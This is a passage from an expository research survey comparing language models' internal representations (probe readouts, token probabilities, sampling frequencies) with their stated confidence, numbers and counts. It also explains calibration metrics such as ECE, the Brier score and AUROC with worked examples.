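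Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to confidence. Two models might give the same birth date for a little-known person, one plainly and the other with "I think" and "not sure". If neither has a better candidate, both should give that date every time, however unsure they are. Wagner and Abend conclude that a gap between a model's wording and the probability of its answer need not be a fault. This challenges the earlier definition of faithfulness, under which a confident model is one that would probably repeat its answer.

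### The case for written probabilities

Wagner and Abend propose having the model write the probability in its answer, which they call second-order prediction. Training for accuracy can push the token probability of "heads" towards 1, but it creates no comparable pressure to misstate the chance of heads. If the model's information implies 70%, "70%" is the most accurate reply. They concede that written probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but attribute this to gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which further training can address.

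Nakkiran and colleagues tested this argument's claim that token probabilities are a poor guide to truth. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they took the most common answer among the model's 50 replies and treated its share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

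Their explanation is that pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct text. Suppose a model puts 0.7 on answers that are right 60% of the time. If we treat right and wrong as the only two outcomes, its average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the penalty to 0.673. Training should remove errors this easy to fix, as long as the network can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed.

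Outside those conditions, calibration often failed. Instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident. Among three Mistral-7B models, the base model and the one trained on example responses were better calibrated than the one trained on preferences between responses. Base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the replies was much lower than its accuracy.

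Wagner and Abend's warning therefore fits the instruction-tuned models that most people use, but it is too broad for base models that give short answers. Testing their claim that written probabilities are better requires experiments that compare what models write with how they sample.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to produce a 0 or a 1 with a given probability, making 100 requests for each of 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's share of 1s missed the target by 0.25 on average. Giving both probabilities reduced the error to 0.12. Averaged over four phrasings, each of the four models missed by about 0.20.

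The same Llama model did much better at recognising distributions. Xiao and colleagues generated sets of 100 flips in Python and asked the model whether each set came from a coin with a given bias. It reliably rejected wrong biases but sometimes rejected correct ones too. Its accuracy on correct biases dropped sharply when it judged flips it had produced itself. The model can therefore judge a distribution that it can't sample from, although recognising a distribution is not the same as describing it.

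Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested how accurately models sample from a distribution and how accurately they describe it. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. When they asked GPT-4o for one draw from a distribution with 70% A and 30% B, it answered A in all 200 calls, a distance of 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average distance was 0.52 for single draws and 0.03 when the model described the distribution in one reply.

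A higher temperature could not have corrected the draws. On some targets, the top two logits differed by more than 14. Turning a difference of 14 into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions to find where the failure comes from. The comparison covered only sampling, on five targets with 200 draws each.

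| Model family | Average distance, base | Average distance, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Llama model was one exception to this pattern. On the 70/30 target, it sampled better than its base, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.15. But in OLMo-2, whose developers released a model from every stage of training, the average distance grew at each stage after pretraining, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and then 0.44. A Qwen model that had extra pretraining on other text, but no instruction tuning, was no worse than its base.

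The prompt in these tasks contained the distribution, so the model could describe it almost perfectly just by restating it. Jang and colleagues' survey test is more informative because the model was not given the distribution it had to describe. They took 100 opinion questions with known results from American respondents and asked GPT-4o to answer each one as 100 different people. The pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real results. When GPT-4o was instead asked for the whole distribution in a single request, the distance was 0.22.

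A model can also fail to state a distribution's probabilities even when it names the distribution correctly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, and it put a token probability of 0.678 on heads. For five of six types of distribution, the model named the type and parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. But when they asked it to write out the probability of each outcome, its lists were at a median distance of 0.71 from the targets, no closer than its draws.

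Token probabilities at a single step can also misrepresent how a model samples over a longer output. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for lists of hundreds of numbers drawn from a stated distribution. With nine options, DeepSeek-v3's token probabilities at each step differed from the target by 0.18 per option on average, because the model usually put almost all the probability on one number. Averaged over the whole list, the probabilities differed from the target by only 0.016.

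### Which is the model's probability?

If we want the probability that a capable model assigns to an event in the world, we have better reason to use its description. The survey test supports this, and Smolin and Wilder provide broader evidence. They gave several models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 separate prompts for each case, some to get a probability and others to get a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

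They then tested whether one hidden number *z* per case, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 answers. In their statistical model, the chance of a "yes" decision rises with *z*:

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β above 0,

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α and β differ between prompts. For strong models, a *z* inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. A single written probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together in the best models, but noticeably less in weak ones.

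This shows that strong models' written probabilities rank cases much as their decisions do. It can't show that a written 70% is the right size, because Smolin and Wilder used the written probabilities to set the scale of *z*. Their *z* also comes entirely from outputs, so it doesn't identify anything in the hidden states.

Sampled answers are the better comparison when the question is what the model will do next. They may also contain some of the information in the model's description of its answer distribution. Jang and colleagues found that shuffling the options and rephrasing the survey questions brought Qwen3-8B's pooled answers closer to the distribution the model described, reducing the distance from 0.51 to 0.29. But GPT-4o's errors in describing and in sampling were uncorrelated across the 100 survey questions, which is hard to explain if both simply read out the same quantity.

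Even where the model's description performs best, it can't be the internal quantity we compare with stated confidence, because it is itself a stated number. Comparing one written probability with another tests only whether the model's statements are consistent.

### Do the measurements reveal degrees of belief?

Keeling and Street doubt that any of these experiments establishes what a model believes. They first question whether models have degrees of belief at all. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because it is trained to mimic human language. Skills such as spatial reasoning might depend on degrees of belief, but they might also come from statistical patterns in text. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, which shows that hidden states contain information about truth. But they note that probes could also succeed if the model had desires that happened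 to correlate with the truth. The probes' success also doesn't show that the state they detect comes in degrees.

Their second concern is how to measure confidence. A single stated confidence depends partly on chance, although a researcher could ask 100 times and see whether the replies cluster, say between 93% and 97%. Fixing the temperature removes one distortion from sampling frequencies, but they find no account of why those frequencies should reliably reflect beliefs. They also know of no satisfactory rule that connects token probabilities, which apply to pieces of text, with beliefs, which are about propositions.

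Nakkiran and colleagues' theory partly fills the second gap by explaining why base models' answer frequencies should track accuracy. It doesn't show that the frequencies express a belief, and it doesn't cover models tuned by reward.

Smolin and Wilder's results support a different reply, based on the philosophical view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its actions well enough. Strong models come close to meeting that standard in the three areas tested. Keeling and Street would not consider this enough, because they think researchers mean states that cause behaviour by these terms. Still, one graded state would be a simple explanation for 16 related answers, which strengthens the argument that Keeling and Street called inconclusive.

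Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, also ties belief to behaviour. He separates the bare network, which only maps text to token probabilities, from the chat system built around it. On that view, it would be odd to look for a belief in a token probability alone. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* cites a stricter standard from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. It also cites a finding that models' stated degrees of belief violate basic axioms of probability, which counts against coherence.

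A researcher can compare a stated confidence of 95% with a specific quantity, such as a 60% sampling frequency, without settling this dispute. But they would need a separate argument to call that quantity "the model's confidence."

### A rule of choice

The right candidate depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Quantity to use | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model give this answer again? | Sampling frequency, grouped by meaning | Keep the prompt and temperature that users will have |
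| How strongly does the model favour one of a few fixed options? | Token probability of each option | Expect values near 0 or 1 after instruction tuning |
| Does the model accept a particular claim? | Probability of "true", divided by the total for "true" and "false" | Average over several phrasings |
| Does the network hold information about whether its answer is right? | Correctness probe | Test it on new kinds of question |
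| How likely is an event, as far as the model can tell? | Written probability | Check it against the model's decisions |

A stated confidence estimates the chance that an answer is right, so it is best compared with a signal of correctness in the hidden states at the end of the answer, before the model is asked for a rating. A probe can locate such a signal, and steering or patching can then test whether it affects the stated number. When the hidden states are unavailable, the usual substitute is how often the model gives the same answer across repeated samples. This substitute is easiest to defend for short answers from base models and hardest to defend for models tuned with reinforcement learning, which may repeat their best guess every time even when that guess is doubtful.

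## Comparing encoded quantities with stated answers about them

The size of 5.7 × 10² and the number of words in a list have known, exact values, unlike a model's confidence in an answer. For such quantities, researchers can compare the true value with both the value a probe decodes from the model's hidden states and the model's stated answer.

### How researchers look for a number's size

Researchers usually estimate an encoded quantity with a linear probe. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained one to predict a number's base-2 logarithm from the hidden state at the numeral's last token. For 570, the target is about 9.15. A prediction that is 0.03 too high overstates the number by about 2%, because 2^0.03 is about 1.02.

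At the best layers of Mistral-7B, the median error was 2.3% for numbers in artificial questions and 19% for numbers in scientific papers. The lower figure depends on the narrow format of the questions. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals accounted for 56% of the variation in size among numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained only on scientific notation accounted for 34% among ordinary decimals. Training on both notations raised this to over 99%.

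Another method measures the distances between hidden states. If a model spaces numbers logarithmically, its states for 10 and 20 should be as far apart as its states for 500 and 1,000. If it spaces them evenly, the second distance should be 50 times the first.

Researchers also look for periodic codes, which repeat at regular intervals. The simplest places *n* at the point (cos(2π*n*/10), sin(2π*n*/10)). The numbers 7, 17 and 47 all land on the same point, so this code carries the last digit but no information about size. Adding separate circles for tens and hundreds gives a digit-by-digit code, and adding a coordinate that grows with *n* turns a circle into a helix. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites evidence for waves, helices and separate circuits for each digit. Some models process numbers digit by digit even when they read a three-digit number as a single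 token.

### Logarithmic, linear or digit by digit

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) make the case for logarithmic spacing in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, found each group's average position along a line through the hidden states, and measured the factor β by which the steps between groups grow. β would be 10 if the numbers were evenly spaced and 1 if they were logarithmically spaced.

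The result depended on how they chose the line. When they used the direction along which the states vary most, β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 across six models, which is logarithmic or close to it. When they used the direction that best predicted the numbers, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.87.

An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose the hidden state for *n* is (10 ln *n*, *n*/1000). Between 1 and 1,000, the first entry grows by 69 and the second by only 1, so distances between states are almost entirely logarithmic. But a linear probe with weights of 0 and 1,000 recovers *n* exactly. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that the hidden states are evenly spaced.

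The word "linear" also causes confusion. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Fangwei Zhu and colleagues as evidence for linear encoding, while Yuchi and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that models encode a number's logarithm linearly.

Text length may also contribute to the apparent number line. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings about as long as the numbers. In two of the six models, Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the strings were also ordered along the main direction, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.94 and 0.96 for numbers. But that direction accounted for much less of the variation among letter strings than among numbers.

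### Cacioli's attempt to reconcile the accounts

Cacioli used methods from psychophysics to settle the dispute. The main experiment tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each item appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged each item's hidden states over its five sentences, measured how far apart each pair of averages was, and correlated the ranking of these gaps with the rankings expected under logarithmic and linear spacing.

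Cacioli tested two models on three kinds of quantity at 16 layers, giving 96 combinations. The correlation with the logarithmic pattern ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, and linear spacing was never the best fit. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the logarithmic pattern reached 0.93 to 0.96 and the linear one 0.51 to 0.69. But neighbouring layers share most of their content, so the 96 results are closer to six independent ones. Cacioli also accepts that other smoothly compressed scales would produce similar correlations.

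On this account, linear probes succeed because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges. The logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distances, compared with only 8–15% for its digit count.

This result doesn't rule out digit codes. The number of digits is different from the digits themselves, and of the test numbers from 10 upwards, all but 15 end in zero, so a circular code for the last digit could hardly have shown up. Cacioli planned to test for periodic codes only if the other patterns fitted badly, so that test was never run. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all the kinds of language model it compares have periodic structure, but that only certain training conditions produce states that a linear probe can separate. A model could well use a logarithmic code for rough size and a periodic one for exact digits.

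### Orderly geometry and chance answers

Cacioli also asked the models to compare quantities, for example whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. On numbers, Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. On durations and distances, both scored between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing, although their hidden states for these quantities were as orderly as those for numbers.

The questions mixed units, so this result may not show a model failing to report what it encodes. To compare a year with 200 days, a model must convert one into the other. Cacioli found that hidden states for the same quantity in different units were less alike than states for different quantities in the same unit. The state for "120 seconds" was therefore not close to the state for "2 minutes", and the models may have had no common scale of duration to report. States that cluster by unit could still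 look ordered by duration, since longer durations are usually given in larger units. The study plan called for a repeat with a single unit in this case, but Cacioli did not run it.

The prompt's format can also cause failures. Mistral scored 50% when comparing plain digits, such as 47 and 83, because it favoured one answer position. In another part of the study, the two models compared digits with 97.6% and 99.4% accuracy.

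To test whether the encoded size affects answers, Cacioli steered the hidden states along a direction for size. At layer 5 of Llama, where the geometry is weak, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as steering in random directions. At layer 23, where the geometry is clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of random steering. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral, where steering along the size direction had 2.9 times the effect of random steering at an early layer and 2.3 times at a late one.

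The steering direction came from a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to 26 numbers, and such a probe can fit almost any labels perfectly. Cacioli compared this direction with the main direction of variation among the states, and the two agreed reasonably well. Late layers might still use size in a way that steering along a single direction doesn't affect. Even so, the layer that represents a quantity most clearly may not be the one that affects the answer.

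### Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?

In Yuchi and colleagues' main experiment, models compared a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. The researchers generated 11,200 mixed-notation problems with numbers of two to nine digits and used 8,000 for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for testing.

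The researchers measured the stated answer after showing the model one solved example. For the internal comparison, they gave the question without an example and trained a probe to identify the larger number from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the same 8,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test problems.

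| Model | Probe | Stated, one example | Stated, fine-tuned | Stated, fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
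| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 92.1%, so the near-chance results don't extend to more capable models. Outside researchers can't probe these two because OpenAI doesn't release their hidden states. For the same reason, most comparisons of internal and stated quantities use open models, which are usually smaller and less capable than the leading ones.

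### Do the models know more than they say?

The title of Yuchi and colleagues' paper says that models know more about numbers than they can say. The first two columns of the table seem to support this, but the probe learned from 8,000 labelled problems, while the model had one example.

That example also misled some models. It listed the larger number first, and the prompt ended by asking for an answer in the same format.

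Llama-2-7B chose the number in the same position every time, and when the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, it switched to the other position. Mistral-7B did much the same, though less consistently. Both models therefore scored about 50% because they copied the example's pattern. All the models improved when given up to five examples, but the small ones still guessed when the numbers were within about 7% of each other.

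The comparison is fairer after fine-tuning because the model and the probe have learned from the same 8,000 problems. The average gap between them shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5. This shows that much of the original gap came from unfamiliarity with the task, but not that the original models could have given the same answers, since fine-tuning changes the network.

A linear probe may also make a comparison that the network never made. If the final hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers, the probe can subtract one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this. In four of the seven models, the classification probe stayed accurate for close pairs, where probes that estimated the sizes or their ratio were too noisy. They infer that these models make the comparison internally.

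To test whether better internal representations improve stated answers, Yuchi and colleagues added the probe's error to the quantity that fine-tuning minimises:

total loss = language loss + 0.02 × probe loss.

The extra loss term pushes the network towards hidden states from which a probe can tell which number is larger. It removed 38% of the errors left after ordinary fine-tuning, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. The term might help simply because it teaches the correct answer a second time. Yuchi and colleagues did not alter the hidden states while a model was answering, which would have been a more direct test.

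Part of the remaining gap may arise because information that becomes clear only in late layers comes too late for the rest of the network to use. Across the seven models, stated answers were more accurate where probes on the first three layers were more accurate.

### Economic statistics

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, studied quantities that are not given in the prompt, so the model must recall or estimate them. They gave Llama 3 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded the number it wrote. They also trained a linear probe to estimate the same statistic from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and tested the probe on counties in states excluded from its training data.

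The main measure is rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put all the counties or firms in the right order and about 0 when their order is unrelated to the true one. It ignores scale, so a model that overstated every unemployment rate by half would still score 1. Since a consistently distorted scale would not lower the score, a low score means that the stated numbers have lost information.

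| Statistic | Probe | Stated number |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Share of a county's mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people in a county | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Firm's total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Firm's cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Firm's price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The model's stated numbers were about as good as the probe's for common statistics. The model gave the exact population of many counties, which the probe could not do. For less common statistics, the model's answers clustered on a few values.

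These probes used 80% of the available data for training. Buckmann and colleagues also trained probes on 25, 50 and 100 labelled examples, and the probes trained on just 50 beat the stated number on nearly all the statistics. They don't give average errors for this comparison. In a separate test, adding hidden-state data to standard methods for filling gaps in a dataset reduced the average error by 14% for US counties.

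The hidden states may not contain an estimate of each statistic, because the probe might build one from more general information, such as whether a county is rural or wealthy. For most of the financial statistics, the probe worked as well on a prompt containing only the firm's name as on the full sentence, even though the name alone gave the model no reason to estimate anything. Probes trained on other statistics were also no more accurate than the stated numbers when tested on a new one, so the hidden states don't seem to hold all these quantities on one common scale.

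Another experiment gives better evidence that the model loses information when it states a number. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate statistics from the model's hidden states, using true values for other statistics and the model's stated numbers for the target statistic. The network was trained without true values for the target, but its estimates had rank correlations 7.2 percentage points higher on average than those of the stated numbers. The hidden states evidently helped filter out some of the errors in the model's answers.

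The reasoning model QwQ-32B used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the model it was built from, but its answers were not consistently better overall. It did much better on the three county statistics where the original model was worst. On most statistics, a probe on the original model was still more accurate than either model's stated answers.

### Counts that guide behaviour without a number word

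A model can also use a count that it never states. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The network adds up token lengths to keep a running count of characters, and its hidden states for successive counts lie along a curve. Later steps compare the count with the line width to estimate how much space is left. Interventions confirmed that this mechanism affects the line breaks, and the researchers found character sequences that disrupt the count.

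In a similar task, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in one model's hidden states for counts of 20 to 150 characters. Removing the helix had little effect on line breaks within that range, apparently because the model had other information to rely on, but it increased errors on wider lines.

### Objects in images and repetitions in video

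In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training boards had no more than 49 stones. Its stated counts were always correct for up to 49 stones and always wrong for 50 or more.

The researchers trained a probe, using only boards with up to 49 stones, to detect whether each part of the image contained a black stone, then added up the detections. The total was correct up to 120. They call it the model's "hidden number", but they did the addition outside the network, so the total shows that the network still distinguished the stones, not that it had counted them. Within the trained range, hiding the internal data for one to five stones lowered the stated count by exactly that number, so the model used this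 information.

A comparison task provides better evidence of an internal quantity. The model had to decide whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same number of items. For 50 to 99 stones, Pang and colleagues report accuracy above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, although accuracy fell towards the upper end of that range. Like people who call 100 dots "fifty" but can still tell which of two arrays is larger, the model had information about quantity that was missing from its stated numbers.

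In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) compared internal and stated counts in larger models. They showed the models video clips of an action, such as an exercise, repeated 1 to 20 times, and asked for the count. They then trained a probe on 1,000 labelled clips to predict the count from the final hidden state, which the model also uses to produce its answer. The table gives the average error in repetitions.

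| Clips | Model | Stated count | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 1–20 repetitions | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Real, 1–20 repetitions | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Real, 14–20 repetitions | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 6.35 | 2.75 |
| Real, 14–20 repetitions | Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.43 | 3.54 |
| Synthetic, 1–20 repetitions | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic, 1–20 repetitions | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.77 | 0.59 |

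The probe had the advantage of being fitted to counts that all lay between 1 and 20. Always answering "10" would give an average error of 5, which beats three of the four stated results for the full range. The probe's error was much lower than that, so it must have drawn on information about the clips. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal shuffled the labels for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, the probe's error rose to 6.57.

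Longer videos usually contain more repetitions, so the probe might have picked up duration rather than the count. The synthetic clips, which show simple changes such as a flashing disc, rule this out because they all last four seconds and the probe's error was lowest on them. But the models' answers clustered on a few numbers. This clustering fits an unfaithful report better than a distorted mapping, under which the answers would still rise with the count.

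### Items in a list

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count the words in lists of 3 to 15 words. On lists of common words, the models gave the right number 30% to 89% of the time. A probe on the final layer was right 92% to 98% of the time. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe was still right 85% to 96% of the time. With randomly reassigned labels, it was right about 7% of the time.

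The errors differed between models. Qwen2.5-32B tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. It was always right for lists of ten common words but was right only 5% of the time for lists of eleven. Llama-3.1-70B usually gave numbers that were too low. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked three of the models to number the items before answering, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%.

The internal count that the probe reads also has limits. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items gave average readings of about 10 for all lists of 11 to 15 items, so it had not identified a scale that continues above 10.

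Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, looked for where wrong answers arise in the network. When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B always answered "8" and Llama-3.2-3B always answered "14". Probes could recover the correct count at every layer after the input. In the smaller model, a single block near the end of the network changed the leading answer to "8". Removing the equivalent blocks in the models that failed changed their wrong answers.

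The probe results are weaker evidence than the block results. Venkatesh fitted each probe to only 13 prompts. Each extra "apple" also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have detected the length of the text.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) also attributes the errors to the output stage. In the models it describes, the hidden states contain the right count, but other tokens score higher than the correct digit. Training only the part of the output layer that scores nine digits, on 600 to 800 examples, recovered 92% of the answers for the digit 1 but only 31% for the digit 7.

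Most of these list probes read the hidden state at the last token before the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested whether the count in that state affects the model's answer. In six open models, changing the count there almost never changed the answer. Changing it at the positions of all the listed items, from the middle layers onwards, shifted the answer in three of the six, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the internal count. In those three models, the answer depends on the count stored with the items, and a probe at the last token may be reading a copy that doesn't affect the answer.

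## Measuring whether stated confidence loses information or only uses the scale differently

A single answer can't show whether a stated confidence is wrong, since 70% is compatible with the answer being either right or wrong. Researchers therefore use hundreds of answers to assess calibration (how closely stated confidence matches accuracy) and discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones). Using the scale differently can worsen calibration but leaves discrimination intact, whereas stated confidence that loses internal information discriminates less well than the internal state does.

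### How people turn confidence into a rating

*Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Aitchison, Bang and colleagues, 2015) assumes that a person first computes an internal confidence variable and then compares it with thresholds to choose a rating. If the thresholds on a three-point scale are 0.6 and 0.8, an internal value of 0.7 becomes a "2". The thresholds are a response mapping, like the grid that turns an impression of how many dots there are into a number word.

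The same identification problem arises if each trial provides only a single number as evidence, so the researchers chose a task with two pieces of evidence per trial. Their 26 participants saw two brief displays and judged which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast.

Suppose the two displays produce signals of 0.1 and 0.5 in one trial, and 0.6 and 0.8 in another. The first trial should feel more certain if confidence depends on the difference between the signals, and the second should if it depends only on the stronger signal. No set of rating thresholds can reverse this order, so the ratings can show which quantity a person uses. Participants who chose a display and then rated their confidence mostly behaved as if they were computing the probability of being right. When participants gave the choice and the rating in a single response, about half of them seemed to use only the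 signal from the display they chose.

*Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos, 2022) models this process as a person reading out the evidence behind a decision, converting it into an internal confidence and then reporting a rating. Noise can enter at the readout or at the report, and a bias can multiply or shift either the evidence or the confidence. For example, evidence as large as one standard deviation of the sensory noise gives an 86% chance of being right, but someone who overweights the evidence by half would have a confidence of 94%. This bias raises every confidence value but preserves the order, whereas noise can also change the order.

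Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish bias, a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings, from sensitivity (the same thing as discrimination), the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones. They add that measuring either one takes many ratings from the same person. A single overall rating of one's own memory could be too high because of a general bias or because the person can't tell good performance from bad.

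### Noise that looks like overconfidence

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in stated probabilities can look like overconfidence even when the underlying judgements have no such bias. In an invented example, a person answers three groups of 100 questions. Their internal confidence is exactly 0.5 in the first group, 0.7 in the second and 0.9 in the third, and they get 50%, 70% and 90% right. In each group, they state their internal confidence correctly 80 times and state each of the other two numbers 10 times by mistake.

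The answers stated at 90% now include 80 from the easy group, 10 from the middle group and 10 from the hard group. Of these 100 answers, 72 + 7 + 5, or 84, are expected to be right, so the person seems overconfident. The answers stated at 50% are right 56% of the time, so the person seems underconfident there. The average stated number is still 70%, which matches the overall accuracy.

Sorting the answers by difficulty creates a similar illusion. The person's stated confidence averages 56% on hard questions and 84% on easy ones, so the person seems overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and Guggenmos and Wyart note that random errors alone can explain it.

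Language models can have the same problem, because their stated confidence is usually sampled partly at random. A curve that shows overconfidence at the top of the scale is therefore not enough to show a distorted mapping. Averaging several ratings of the same answer would reduce this noise but not a consistent distortion.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and calculate

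ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, and the last two terms are averages for the bin. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence misses accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the confidence in an answer and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer stated with 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better for both measures.

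AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*c*_right > *c*_wrong) + ½ · P(*c*_right = *c*_wrong).

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get the higher confidence.

Confidence ratings can have a perfect AUROC and a very poor ECE. Fleming and Lau describe a person who gets 60% of questions right and states 90% confidence for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. The AUROC is 1 because every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.38.

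A strictly increasing remapping *g* can change ECE but never AUROC. AUROC depends only on how the confidences of right answers compare with those of wrong ones, and *g* preserves both order and ties. A mapping that merges different values, such as one that turns both 0.5 and 0.7 into "90%", can change AUROC. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), as cited in Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), found that more than 78% of models' ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers.

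### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same three groups of 100 questions and get 50%, 70% and 90% of them right. Each cell gives the internal confidence first and the stated confidence second.

| Model | 50% right | 70% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, stated as 80% | 0.70, stated as 90% | 0.90, stated as 95% |
| B | 0.80, stated as 80% | 0.90, stated as 90% | 0.95, stated as 95% |
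| C | 0.50, stated as 70% | 0.70, stated as 70% | 0.90, stated as 70% |

Model A's stated numbers differ from its accuracy by 30, 20 and 5 points, so their ECE is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.183. To find the AUROC, we compare each of the 210 right answers with each of the 90 wrong ones, which makes 18,900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 10,700 pairs and ties in 5,500. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 13,450 / 18,900, or 0.71.

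| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, internal | 0 | 0.183 | 0.71 |
| A, stated | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.71 |
| B, internal | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.71 |
| B, stated | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.71 |
| C, internal | 0 | 0.183 | 0.71 |
| C, stated | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

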